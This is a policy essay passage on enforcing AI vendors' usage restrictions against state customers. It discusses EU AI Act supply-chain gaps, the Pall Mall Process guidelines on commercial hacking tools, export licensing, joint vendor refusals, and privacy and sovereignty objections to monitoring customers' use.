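Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires model developers to give integrators information about a model's abilities and limits, including at least the items listed in Annex XII, one of which is the acceptable-use policy. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose "systemic risks", a category for the most capable models (European Commission, *Article 53*). An integrator that lacks this information can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), but not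 anonymously. A separate whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports from people who work with providers or deployers.

Articles 25 and 53 mostly require information to pass down the supply chain, from developer to integrator. But a developer needs information from the integrator to enforce a usage restriction, and neither article requires the integrator to tell it who the final user is or what has gone wrong. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts with some suppliers to high-risk systems. These could include a clause requiring integrators to report misuse, which would take the AI Office almost no work to add.

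The Act has other gaps. Its high-risk duties for police and border systems will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it would not have applied to the Pentagon's demands. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who fine-tune a model become its provider only in exceptional cases, so a company that trains away a model's refusals may escape a model provider's duties.

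CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) adds that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles the Act defines. This matches the surveillance cases, where one firm could be the reseller, installer and support provider.

### The Pall Mall Process and export licences

The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024 to control commercial hacking tools, offers the most direct model for international rules. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) calls for export licences that name the end user and a defined lawful purpose. It also suggests excluding irresponsible vendors from government contracts and requiring government suppliers to know their vendors and customers. But the code is voluntary, and governments commit only to "exploring opportunities" for these two procurement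 measures.

On 11 November 2026, 14 of the 43 countries represented at the conference endorsed a second set of guidelines, this time for commercial hacking firms. The 14 include Britain, France, the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan. Under the guidelines, vendors should vet customers, build in technical safeguards, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse, according to *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026). Vendors that don't comply face no penalty. The French foreign ministry also said that the guidelines do not question uses that states consider legitimate for national security. Most of the serious disputes arise over those uses.

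Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, reports that civil society groups asked for mandatory kill switches, but the final guidelines leave them out. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said there is no real mechanism for reporting what countries have done. Without one, nobody can tell whether the rules have changed any sales. Amirfar (2026), in *Tackling Spyware Abuse*, wants states to work towards a binding framework, and the spyware record supports that.

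Export licensing could already apply to some AI sales. Brockmann's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2026) sets out how states can apply existing controls to commercial hacking tools, though delegates also discussed how AI might affect the process.

Governments could reasonably require a licence before a developer installs a frontier model on the machines of a foreign police, military or intelligence agency. Licensing every foreign chatbot subscription would be absurd, but there would be far fewer sales to these agencies. The licence could require tamper-proof logs, an expiry date and a named final user. The weak point is the licensing government. Greek officials, for example, approved the sale of Predator spyware to Madagascar.

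### Vendors refusing together

If every leading developer refused the same uses, a government could not replace one with another the same day, so the restrictions would have more effect than any single vendor's. There is little precedent for this. Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to IHRB, but OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's break with it.

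An agreement between rivals not to supply a customer could also break competition law, which tends to treat such boycotts with suspicion. Governments would have good reason to worry if a few companies could jointly withhold an important technology. Developers can more safely support the same published standard and each decide separately to follow it. Better still, a legislature could write the limit into law, since Anthropic's two prohibitions concern questions that a legislature should settle.

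### Privacy, sovereignty and rivals

Customers will object that monitoring exposes their confidential work. Ansari compares checking individual queries to communications surveillance, and says the law on it is less developed than the technology. The objection is serious, because a store of customers' prompts would attract hackers and governments.

The objection is strongest against reading everything all the time, which enforcement does not require. A host can keep encrypted logs for a short period, preserve them after a complaint, and open them only when its business records already give grounds for suspicion. Customers could also hold the encryption keys, as Amazon plans for some of them. A customer under suspicion might refuse to unlock the logs, so the contract would have to treat refusal as a reason for suspension, as NSO's does.

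Governments will object to foreign companies supervising their police or armed forces, and they have a point, especially when the company answers to another state's courts and intelligence agencies. Ansari notes that a single request can come from one country, go to a provider based in a second and run in a data centre in a third. A local regulator or court could do much of the monitoring instead, with the vendor promising to act on its findings. Ansari adds that much of the world has little influence over how companies train AI models, so it can mainly enforce rules about how the models are used. Such rules can give a smaller state more control over AI, but they protect its citizens only if the regulator is independent of the police.

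Vendors will warn that a less scrupulous competitor will take the business, as Geedge did in Pakistan. An AI customer may not even need another vendor, because it can download a capable model for free. A well-funded state determined to carry out surveillance will probably find a way to do it even if one vendor refuses.

This argument is less persuasive for other customers. A police contractor that has built its product on one hosted model would have to test and partly rebuild the product to switch, and may prefer to drop a single forbidden feature. Vendors also lose less business by refusing when buyers reward restraint, so conditions in public procurement would help. After the Pall Mall meeting, Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre argued for binding conditions on public purchases and scrutiny across the supply chain. The US government is currently doing the opposite,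 asking its AI suppliers to accept any lawful use.
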